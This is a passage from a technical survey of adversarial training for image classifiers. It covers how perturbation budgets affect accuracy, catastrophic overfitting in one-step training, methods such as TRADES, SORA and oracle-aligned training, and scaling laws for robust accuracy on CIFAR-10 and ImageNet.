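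Suppose β = 3, and a network gives a clean picture of a frog a 90% probability of being a frog and 10% of being a deer. The worst allowed perturbation changes these to 60% and 40%. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the second is 3 × 0.23 = 0.68, so the total loss is about 0.78. Now suppose the network gives the clean picture only 70% and 30%, with the same 60% and 40% under attack. The total falls to 0.42 because the network is less sure of the clean picture, even though it is no better at resisting the attack. The standard loss would be −ln 0.6 = 0.51 in both cases.

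TRADES therefore rewards less confident predictions on clean images, and a larger ε strengthens the reward because the attack can move the probabilities further. Some loss of confidence can be useful. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compared TRADES with standard adversarial training, both trained at 8/255, and found TRADES 1.5 points behind at a test budget of 3/255 but 3 points ahead at 17/255. But lower confidence doesn't explain why TRADES fails at 16/255, since accuracy fell there as well.

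### A frog that looks like a deer

Addepalli and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy loss to the labels. In their example, an attack at 16/255 makes a picture of a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still trains the network to label the picture "frog", and TRADES still trains it to give the same probabilities as for the clean frog. To do either, the network has to give less weight to features that also help it recognise real deer, so it does worse on clean images.

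The conflict gets worse as training succeeds. A robust network ignores most of the fragile patterns that fool an ordinary one, so the only changes that still raise its loss make the frog look like something else. Adversarial training generates its attacks using the network being trained, so as the network becomes more robust, more of its training images have doubtful labels.

The budget at which perturbations start to change what a person sees probably differs between images. Addepalli and colleagues suggest it depends on contrast, because a change of 16/255 is large compared with the differences within a low-contrast image but small compared with those in a high-contrast one. Their low-contrast examples look like another class at budgets where the high-contrast ones are still easy to recognise. They treat 8/255 as too small to change what a person sees in CIFAR-10, but use 4/255 for the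 house numbers in SVHN, many of which have low contrast. These limits come from looking at examples, not from a panel of people like the one that judged altered MNIST digits.

Doubtful labels make training at 16/255 harder but not impossible, because the CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart that some classifier could give every perturbed image its original label.

### Would a smaller training budget be better?

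In an early experiment, training against perturbations smaller than those used in testing could work better. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12, in units of 1/255, and tested them all at 8/255. The best training budget was 4/255, half the test budget. That network had 57.6% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with a margin-based loss, compared with 51.7% for the network trained at 8/255. Doubling the length of training raised these to 60.3% and 53.6%.

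Their unusual training method attacked each image with a single step towards the most confusing wrong class, starting from a random point. It also lowered the correct class's probability in the label from 100% to between 50% and 90% and spread the rest over the other classes, with very little going to the most confusing one.

This is weak evidence for a small budget. Wang and Zhang report that one-step training at 12/255 or 16/255 suffers from gradient masking, so the poor result at 12/255 may come from the attack used in training rather than the budget. Their method also makes the loss flat around each image, on the reasoning that gradient attacks then fail however many steps they take. But gradient masking can also make the loss look flat, and a failed PGD attack doesn't show which one is present. Wang and Zhang also tried perturbations built on other networks, but this is a weak test,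 and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

Addepalli and colleagues found that, with the standard training method, accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 hardly depends on the training budget. Accuracy was 48.6% after training at 8/255, 48.7% at 10/255 and 46.2% at 16/255. They did not try a training budget of 4/255.

### Why training gets stuck at the start

Training against large perturbations can fail even when a network that withstands them exists. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues found that when they started from random weights, the training loss stayed high for perturbations above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference. But when they started from a network that already withstood perturbations of 0.3, five more passes through the training images were enough for 90% accuracy at 0.4. Starting from the weights of an ordinarily trained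 network did not help.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu et al., 2020) explains why the start of training matters. A minimal example is a classifier with one weight w and a single feature x that is +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

1. At w = 0 the classifier ignores its input and gives both classes equal probability.
2. For a positive w, the attacker shifts x by ε towards the wrong class, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w(1 − ε))).
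3. As w starts to grow from zero, the loss falls at a rate of (1 − ε)/2. This is 0.5 without an attacker and 0.05 at ε = 0.9.
4. At ε = 1 the rate is zero. Beyond that, any positive weight makes the loss worse.

The best classifier at ε = 0.9 is still right every time, but the gradient toward it is only a tenth as strong, so training takes much longer to leave the starting point. Liu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier has a perturbation budget beyond which the best weights are all zero, so the classifier gives every image the same answer.

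The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but experiments on them show a similar pattern. Deep networks usually start with small random weights, so their early outputs hardly depend on the image. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With larger perturbation budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved more slowly, and the error on attacked training images took longer to fall.

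Some networks never leave this stage. Most image networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. Adversarial training tends to produce more units that always output zero, because perturbations can't change their output. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for all the training images, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it give a constant output. This is most likely when the network is narrow and the allowed perturbations are large.

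### Why training stays unstable at the end

Late in training, the gradients are instead too large. In ordinary training, they end up close to zero as the weights settle. Liu and colleagues found that in the last 2,000 updates of adversarial training, the gradients were still large, and larger for bigger perturbation budgets, so the weights kept fluctuating.

The cause is that the worst-case image depends on the weights. A tiny update can move the worst case from one side of the permitted region to the other, so that the attack on a frog switches from making it look like a deer to making it look like a bird. The gradient then changes abruptly, since training now has to correct a different error. Liu and colleagues bound the size of the jump:

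**change in gradient ≤ A · (change in weights) + 2εB**

The constants A and B describe how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the image. Smaller updates shrink the first part but not the second. The second part comes from the distance between two possible worst cases and grows in proportion to ε. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

They also found that minima were sharper at larger budgets, meaning that a small change to the weights raised the loss more. They measured sharpness with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and these eigenvalues grew steadily with ε. Moving the weights along the sharpest direction changed the attacks on the same images far more than moving them randomly did, which fits the explanation that the jumps come from the attack.

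Sharp minima often go with poor accuracy on new images, although researchers dispute whether one causes the other. One of Addepalli and colleagues' baselines provides a rough test. It adds adversarial weight perturbation to TRADES, which shifts the weights before each update in the direction that raises the loss and so steers training towards flatter minima. With a training budget of 8/255, the weight perturbation barely changed accuracy at 16/255 (from 19.3% to 19.7%). With a training budget of 16/255, it raised accuracy at 16/255 from 10.1% to 15.9% and accuracy at 8/255 from 35.6% to 40.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%. Flatter minima therefore seem to matter more when the training budget is large, but they recover only part of the lost accuracy.

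Some of the instability appears at any perturbation radius above zero. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained with a fixed, possibly large step size on data that it can separate even under attack. In ordinary training, large steps cause an unstable phase and then make the loss fall faster. Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. For any perturbation radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the radius. The loss also rises again infinitely often. They also show that the loss approaches its minimum on any one dataset, but no single rate holds for all datasets.

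In their experiments with neural networks, when each update used the whole dataset, sharpness rose at first and then drifted down, ending well below the level it hovers around in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues updated the weights on small batches, as most people do, so the sharper minima they found may depend on how the network is trained as well as on ε.

### Catastrophic overfitting

An attack with seven or ten steps makes every round of training take several times as much computation as usual, so many researchers train with fewer steps. This can work surprisingly well. Wang and Zhang compared training with the standard seven small steps to training with two large ones at 8/255, and the networks had 47.2% and 46.2% accuracy, respectively, under 100-step PGD. But training with a single step can fail suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Within about an epoch (one pass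 through the training images), accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. Teymourian and colleagues traced this failure as follows.

1. Early in training, the loss around each image is close to a straight slope. One full-sized step lands near the worst case, and accuracy under the one-step attack matches accuracy under PGD.
2. The loss begins to bend. The network gets better at exactly the distance where the training attack always lands, but not at the distances in between.
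3. A pocket of errors opens between the clean image and that point. The single step jumps over it.
4. The step now lands where the loss is lower than on the clean image. The training examples have become easier than the originals, and training on them bends the loss further.
5. PGD moves in small steps, so it finds the pocket on nearly every image.

The result is a strange accuracy curve. A network with one-step training had 38.2% accuracy against a one-step attack of size 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. The rise between 3/255 and 5/255 would be enough to show the failure. Under PGD, the network's accuracy was at most 0.2% at any of these sizes.

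The bend in the loss is visible shortly before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients at the start and end of the training step, which point in similar directions while the loss is nearly linear. In one run, the gradients began to diverge around batch 3,775, and the two accuracies visibly separated around batch 3,825. One-step training already computes both gradients, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation.

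Their method, SORA, uses a similar comparison to set the length of the next step:

**step = the smaller of 2ε and 0.02 / (1 − v)**

Here v is a running measure of how well the gradients before and after the step agree, and equals 1 if they are identical. At ε = 8/255, the step is capped at 2ε whenever v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0.5, the step shrinks to 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then gives each pixel value its own random fraction of this step, so that the training attack doesn't always land at the same distance.

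### One-step training from 4/255 to 16/255

A longer step is more likely to skip over a small region of misclassified inputs, so large budgets are especially risky for one-step training. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets and measured clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD. Each cell of the table lists clean accuracy first.

| Method | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
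|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

The figures make sense only if each network was tested at the same budget it was trained on. N-FGSM's 29.2% in the last column is close to the 26.7% that Addepalli and colleagues measured at 16/255 for standard training at that budget. When tested at 8/255, their network had 46.7% accuracy.

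The robust accuracy of MultiGrad, which leaves unreliable parts of the gradient out of the attack, falls from 36.7% at 12/255 to zero at 16/255. Its clean accuracy rises slightly, so a check on clean images would not reveal the collapse. ATAS adapts the step to the size of the gradient. Its robust accuracy at 12/255 varied by almost 10 points between runs, probably because only some of them collapsed. N-FGSM, which adds extra random noise before the step, and SORA do not collapse at any budget tested.

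Even these two methods lose accuracy steadily from left to right, but each column changes both the training budget and the attack size. To separate the two, we can use the N-FGSM network trained at 8/255, which had 14.2% accuracy at 17/255. Training at 16/255 roughly doubled accuracy against attacks of about that size, but lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. This is nearly the same tradeoff as with standard training. Avoiding catastrophic overfitting lets training with less compute match training with more, but a large budget still lowers clean accuracy.

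The perturbation size at which one-step training collapses also depends on the images. On the PathMNIST tissue images, N-FGSM already failed at 8/255, with 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 35.5% for SORA. Halving N-FGSM's step length prevented the collapse on those images, but the same change lowered its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%.

A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, and adding steps reduces this danger without removing it. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.5 with a short PGD attack, and it had 80% accuracy against that attack. The network can't be that robust, because no classifier can beat guessing at that budget. An attack with 1,000 smaller steps cut accuracy to 30%, and one that used the full gradient instead of its sign cut it to between 14% and 20%.

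### Growing the budget during training

If the difficulty comes from starting with random weights, it makes sense to begin with a small perturbation budget ε and increase it. Liu and colleagues raised ε gradually from zero to its target and then held it there. The early gradients are then large enough for the network to start learning, and each new budget starts from a network that already withstands a slightly smaller one.

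At a target of 8/255, the gains were small. For a ResNet-18, a linear schedule raised accuracy under 100-step APGD from 42.7% to 44.3% and left clean accuracy at about 81%. For a VGG network, an older design, it raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and accuracy under APGD from 41.8% to 42.3%. The schedule also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

Liu and colleagues reached about 50% with a version that restarted the schedule twice and combined the three networks saved during training. Most of that gain came from combining the networks, since the same procedure with a constant ε reached 49.7%.

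Gradually increasing ε during training has a mixed record at larger budgets. Shaeiri and colleagues raised ε by 0.01 per epoch on MNIST and got 91% accuracy at ε = 0.4, with no loss on clean digits. On CIFAR-10 they tried several linear and exponential schedules, and none produced a good network. Addepalli and colleagues had more success on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and weight perturbation. Growing the budget from 4/255 to 16/255, instead of fixing it at 16/255, raised clean accuracy from 71.6% to 77.2% and accuracy at 8/255 from 47.6% to 50.5%, but lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 25.9% to 24.9%.

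### A few epochs at a larger budget

A simpler method, which Shaeiri and colleagues call extended adversarial training, takes a network already trained with a budget of 8/255 and trains it for five more epochs at a larger one. At 16/255, this raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 18% to 32% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 87% to 75%. At 32/255, accuracy against perturbations of that size rose from 1% to 16%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell much further, to 33%.

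Addepalli and colleagues tested the method with GAMA, alone and combined with TRADES and weight perturbation. The table also includes their own method, oracle-aligned training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
| Standard, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| Standard, extended to 16/255 | 72.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 23.0% |
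| TRADES with weight perturbation, 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation, 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 27.1% | 15.9% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation, extended to 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.6% | 34.4% | 22.6% |
| Oracle-aligned, 16/255 | 80.2% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 22.7% |

Compared with standard training at 8/255, the extension lowers clean accuracy by 9 points, raises accuracy at 16/255 by 7 points, and leaves accuracy at 8/255 unchanged. Training at 16/255 from the start also involves a trade-off, but it loses more accuracy at small perturbations.

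For TRADES with weight perturbation, the extension beats training at 16/255 from the start by 4 to 7 points in every column. Both use the same budget, loss and network design, so the difference must come from the course training took. Much of the harm that a large budget does to TRADES is therefore a failure of optimisation that a better starting point can undo. The extended network still has lower clean accuracy than the one trained with a budget of 8/255, and no starting point in these tests fully closed that gap.

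### A separate budget for each image

A fixed ε treats a picture that the network barely recognises like one that it recognises easily. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, argue that this wastes training effort. The same change raises the loss a lot on an image that is already hard and only a little on an easy one, so easy images need larger changes to be useful in training. One of their two formulas sets the budget from the network's margin on the clean image:

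**εᵢ = ε · exp(α · margin)**

The margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any wrong class, α controls how much the budgets vary, and ε is the usual 8/255. With α = 0.5, an image with a margin of 0.8 gets a budget of about 12/255, and a misclassified image with a margin of −0.4 gets about 6.5/255. The other formula uses the spread of all the class probabilities around the correct class's probability, and its budgets never fall below 8/255.

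Earlier methods searched for each image's budget by attacking the image. Ding and colleagues used the smallest change that causes an error, while Balaji and colleagues raised or lowered the budget depending on whether PGD succeeded. According to Fakorede and colleagues, the first method did no better than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, and the second had lower accuracy than standard training under PGD in its designers' own tests. Fakorede and colleagues report that their formulas improve standard adversarial training and TRADES under strong attacks, without extra computation because they need no search. The formulas make better use of a nominal budget of 8/255, but an improvement at that size doesn't establish that accuracy also improves at other perturbation sizes.

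The margin also doesn't show when a change alters what a person sees. A faint picture of a frog can have a high margin, so the formula would give it a large budget even though a small change might make it look like a deer.

### Oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues designed their method to relax the requirement that a classifier label every altered image of a frog as a frog. The "oracle" is the person whose label counts as correct. A person can't label millions of altered images during training, so the method uses two substitutes for the oracle.

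1. Train with TRADES and weight perturbation while the budget grows from 4/255 to 12/255. At these sizes, the original label is nearly always still right.
2. Between 12/255 and 16/255, alternate between two kinds of batch. In one, the attack has to raise the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original image small. The target is the network's output on the clean image, as in TRADES.
3. In the other kind of batch, the attack has no such restriction, so it may produce frogs that look like deer. The target is now a mixture of the output on the clean image and the output on an even more strongly altered one. The share of the clean output falls gradually from 100% to 80%.

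Suppose the network gives the clean frog image 90% for frog and 5% for deer, and gives the strongly altered version 30% and 60%. If the training target weights the clean output at 80% and the altered output at 20%, it is 78% for frog and 16% for deer. This target allows the network to be less confident about the altered image, where some uncertainty is warranted.

The method comes close to raising accuracy at every perturbation size. Compared with the strongest baseline, TRADES with weight perturbation at 8/255, it lost 0.2 points on clean images and gained 1.3 points at 8/255, 2.5 at 12/255 and 3.1 at 16/255. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy stayed at about 85%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255. Training took about as long as for the baseline.

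Addepalli and colleagues prefer to test at 16/255 with gradient-free attacks because these are less likely to change what the picture shows. Under two such attacks combined, the ResNet-18 had 29.6% accuracy and the baseline had 27.2%, so the gain doesn't depend on this choice of attack.

Standard training at 16/255 is 4 points more accurate than the oracle-aligned method at that budget, but 15 points less accurate on clean images. Removing both substitutes from the oracle-aligned method, while keeping the growing budget, raises accuracy at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9% and lowers clean accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2%. Relaxing the labels therefore adds about 3 points of clean accuracy but loses about 2 points at 16/255. The growing budget had already added between 5 and 6 points of clean accuracy for a loss of one point, so it mattered more than relaxing the labels in these experiments.

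## How far do more data, larger models and more computing help?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *VanillaBench* puts the best result on RobustBench in July 2026 at 75.28%, for a network with 366 million weights trained on hundreds of millions of computer-generated images. Extra scale still helps, but the most detailed estimate implies that a hundred times more computation would add only about four percentage points.

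### Why robust learning needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two Gaussian classes whose means the classifier must learn from examples. Suppose each of d features averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, or the reverse, with noise of standard deviation σ. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the average of the results as its weights.

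1. With n examples, each weight equals the true mean plus a random error of about σ/√n.
2. Without an attack, the errors in different weights mostly cancel out when the classifier adds up the features. One example can be enough, even if every weight is mostly noise.
3. An attacker shifts each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Nothing cancels in this sum, so every error in the weights helps the attacker.
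4. The errors cost about εσ/√n per feature, and the true signal is worth 1 per feature. The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to ε²σ².

For example, with 10,000 features and σ = 5, the approximate accuracies are:

| Training examples | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29% | 0% |
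| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In this model, a single training example is enough for near-perfect clean accuracy, but each further step in the perturbation budget requires about four times as much data. With more data, accuracy collapses at a larger perturbation.

A better learning algorithm can't remove most of this need for extra data. One example is enough for ordinary learning as long as σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level, Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50% if it sees fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. With so few examples, the best estimate of the class mean has only small entries. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input, and the training data then can't help determine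 the input's class.

The amount of extra training data needed depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. Adding a fixed rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are not close to black or white.

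### From 50,000 photographs to millions of generated ones

Adversarially trained networks can be much more robust on their training images than on new ones. In the same study, a CIFAR-10 network classified almost all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Its clean test accuracy was 87%, so its robustness generalised much less well than its clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far less data than robust accuracy did.

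CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generated more with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images like those they were trained on. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) showed that newer diffusion models, which produce more realistic images, also produce more robust classifiers. With 50 million generated images, their best network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network that trains on each image only a few times has little opportunity to memorise it, so it has to learn robustness that carries over to new images.

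Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Pan, Tang and colleagues say in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated training images may inflate scores because they closely resemble the benchmark's test images. If so, networks trained on such images would be less robust on photographs from elsewhere than on the benchmark.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

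**L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′**

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. E′ is what remains when both are unlimited. Both B′ and E′ depend on image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero if the generated images match real ones statistically:

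- E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16
- B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

The other fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A separate fit gives robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, where L is the loss.

We can check the formula on the best network from the study, which had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With the best generator (FID 1.65), the three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of about 0.70, which gives a predicted accuracy of 73.6%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The close agreement is partly luck. The formula predicts accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, and the network also trained on some real photographs.

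The same constants give predictions for larger networks:

| Network and training set | Training computation | Predicted accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million weights, 500 million images | 1× | 73.6% |
| Twice as many of each | 4× | 75.2% |
| Ten times as many of each | 100× | 77.8% |
| Unlimited, same image quality | unlimited | 83.7% |
| Unlimited, perfect image quality | unlimited | 89.8% |

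The last row shows the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. They estimate that even with perfect generated images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Better images raise the plateau by six points.

The plateau is far outside the range of the experiments, so its exact height is uncertain. A second formula, which fits the low-quality generators better, has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of the first formula's 0.48, and the same conversion gives a plateau of about 87%. Both formulas also describe a single training method, and a better method could have a higher limit.

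According to the law, network size and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. Within the range of the experiments, this gave a useful prediction that the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

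Adversarial training is expensive because most of the work goes into the attack. An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes through the network. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, it costs 27:

- 21 to create the altered image;
- 2 to compute the outputs on the clean and altered images;
- 4 to compute the gradients for the weights.

### Attacked images that also fool people

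The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labeled the attacked versions of these images and were right on about 64% on average, compared with almost 90% on the unaltered versions. If people also labeled all 7,371 images that the network got right correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

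Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog in a picture that originally showed a horse. The others no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and people's was an estimated 96.46%.

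The match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but the human estimate is rough. People mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so nearly a third of their errors may be unrelated to the attack. The study had only three participants, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might succeed more often.

Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt Addepalli and colleagues' assumption that changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images are too small to alter what a person sees. It also fits their argument that attacks on more robust networks are more likely to change what the picture shows. The ten-step attack used in training can do this too, and in one example it produced an image that could be either a dog or a horse.

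### What the plateau implies for larger budgets

The constants in the scaling law apply only to networks trained and tested at 8/255, so they can't be used to estimate the plateau at 12/255 or 16/255. But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can still produce the 727 invalid images. A classifier that labels images as people do would get all of those wrong, and probably many more. Its highest possible score is near 90% at 8/255 and can therefore only fall as the budget grows.

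We don't know how fast this limit falls on photographs, but it could fall steeply, since people gave new labels to far more MNIST digits at a budget of 0.4 than at 0.3. To score above the limit at 16/255, a classifier would have to give the original label to pictures that no longer show the original object. Some of the accuracy that networks lose between 8/255 and 16/255 is therefore not worth recovering, however much computation is available.

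### The best results as of late 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard no longer includes all the best results. *VanillaBench* found that the newest networks on RobustBench date from 2024, and two papers report much higher accuracy on ImageNet than the leaderboard does.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Result | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best trained network on RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% |
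| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Same network, modified after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on RobustBench | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | One-billion-weight transformer, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Synthetic-data training, 2025 | not listed | 71.5% |

All three RobustBench leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages. These variations matter little for clean accuracy but help an attacker. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse added 1.6 points of robust accuracy without further training. By the scaling law, the same gain from size alone would take about four times the computation.

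Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained the one-billion-weight transformer on about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. To limit computation, they trained mostly on small images with a weak attack of one or two steps, then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. Training took about 15 times as much computation as the previous record. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken over 300 times as much.

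They also varied the network and the training data separately. The accuracies below are for 20-step PGD.

| Network | Training images | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (base) | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 (large) | ImageNet | 3.4 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 (huge) | ImageNet | 11 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | With 13 million more | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
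| ViT-H/14 | With 13 million more, trained longer | 13 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | With 400 million more | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | With 1.3 billion more | 53 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the huge network took more than three times as much computation as the large one and had slightly lower robust accuracy. With more data, the huge network was clearly better. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 law, in which a larger network reduces only one part of the loss. More varied data helped even without longer training, as the two ViT-L/16 runs with equal computation show.

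Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the 71.54% result in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They used synthetic images and larger networks, but this scaling alone did not guarantee robustness, because the loss could start to oscillate during training and lead to overfitting. They changed the training strategy to limit this.

Making these networks robust still lowers their accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* reaches 91.0% on ImageNet, seven points more than the one-billion-weight robust transformer.

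### More data without adversarial training

Ordinary vision models now train on billions of images, which might make them robust without any adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of altered image:

- random perturbations;
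- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks;
- images with added objects from COCO, another photograph collection;
- common corruptions such as noise and blur (ImageNet-C);
- drawings and other artistic versions of the objects (ImageNet-R).

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six kinds of change, it fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The fitted line for training data runs from about 36% for the smallest set to 23% for the largest. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or model size.

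Data quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, which was trained on carefully selected data, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it.

These results do not extend to the attacks used in the rest of the scaling literature. Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change, and their attacker had no access to the model's gradients. Unlike PGD and AutoAttack, none of the six tests searches for the worst change within a size limit. When Huang and colleagues ran PGD with a limit of 1/255 on 42 pretrained encoders without adversarial training, the attack succeeded on nearly all the images for the median encoder. Large training sets can therefore help a model handle masks, blur and drawings while giving it almost no protection against small, targeted perturbations.

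### Does scaling raise the whole accuracy curve?

Few studies of scaled-up adversarial training test more than one perturbation budget in the same norm. Bartoldson and colleagues tested only at 8/255, and Wang, Li and colleagues used one budget for each of three norms. The effect of scale at other budgets therefore has to be inferred from other evidence.

Up to the perturbation size used in training, accuracy is now higher and falls more slowly as perturbations grow. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network lost 41.5 points of accuracy between clean images and 8/255, or about 5.2 points for each 1/255. The 2024 record network lost 20 points, or 2.5 for each 1/255, under a stronger attack. On ImageNet, the average loss per 1/255 up to 4/255 fell from 5.1 points for the smallest transformer in the table to 3.8 for the largest training run. Only the ImageNet comparison keeps the training method roughly constant,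 so not all of the CIFAR-10 improvement is due to scale.

The gains also extend to attacks that the network did not train against. The one-billion-weight transformer trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but it reached 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the previous best ℓ∞-trained network. At an ℓ1 budget of 75, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 46.7%. Both improvements are larger than the 11.4 points gained in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixels by far more than 4/255, so scaling also helped the network resist changes unlike those it saw in training.

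For perturbations larger than those used in training but measured in the same norm, the best evidence comes from two CIFAR-10 networks, Shaeiri and colleagues' baseline and a stronger network by Rebuffi and colleagues, though they differ in more than scale. Interpolating linearly between the measured points, the stronger network falls to any given accuracy between 53% and 44% at a perturbation about 3/255 larger than the baseline does. Its accuracy does not clearly fall more slowly as the perturbation grows.

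The 2024 record network may behave the same way. Its accuracy has to fall from 74% at 8/255 to 10% or less at very large budgets, but no published test shows whether it falls gradually, as it did for the earlier CIFAR-10 networks, or suddenly, as on MNIST.

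## Do certified and noise-based defences decline in the same way?

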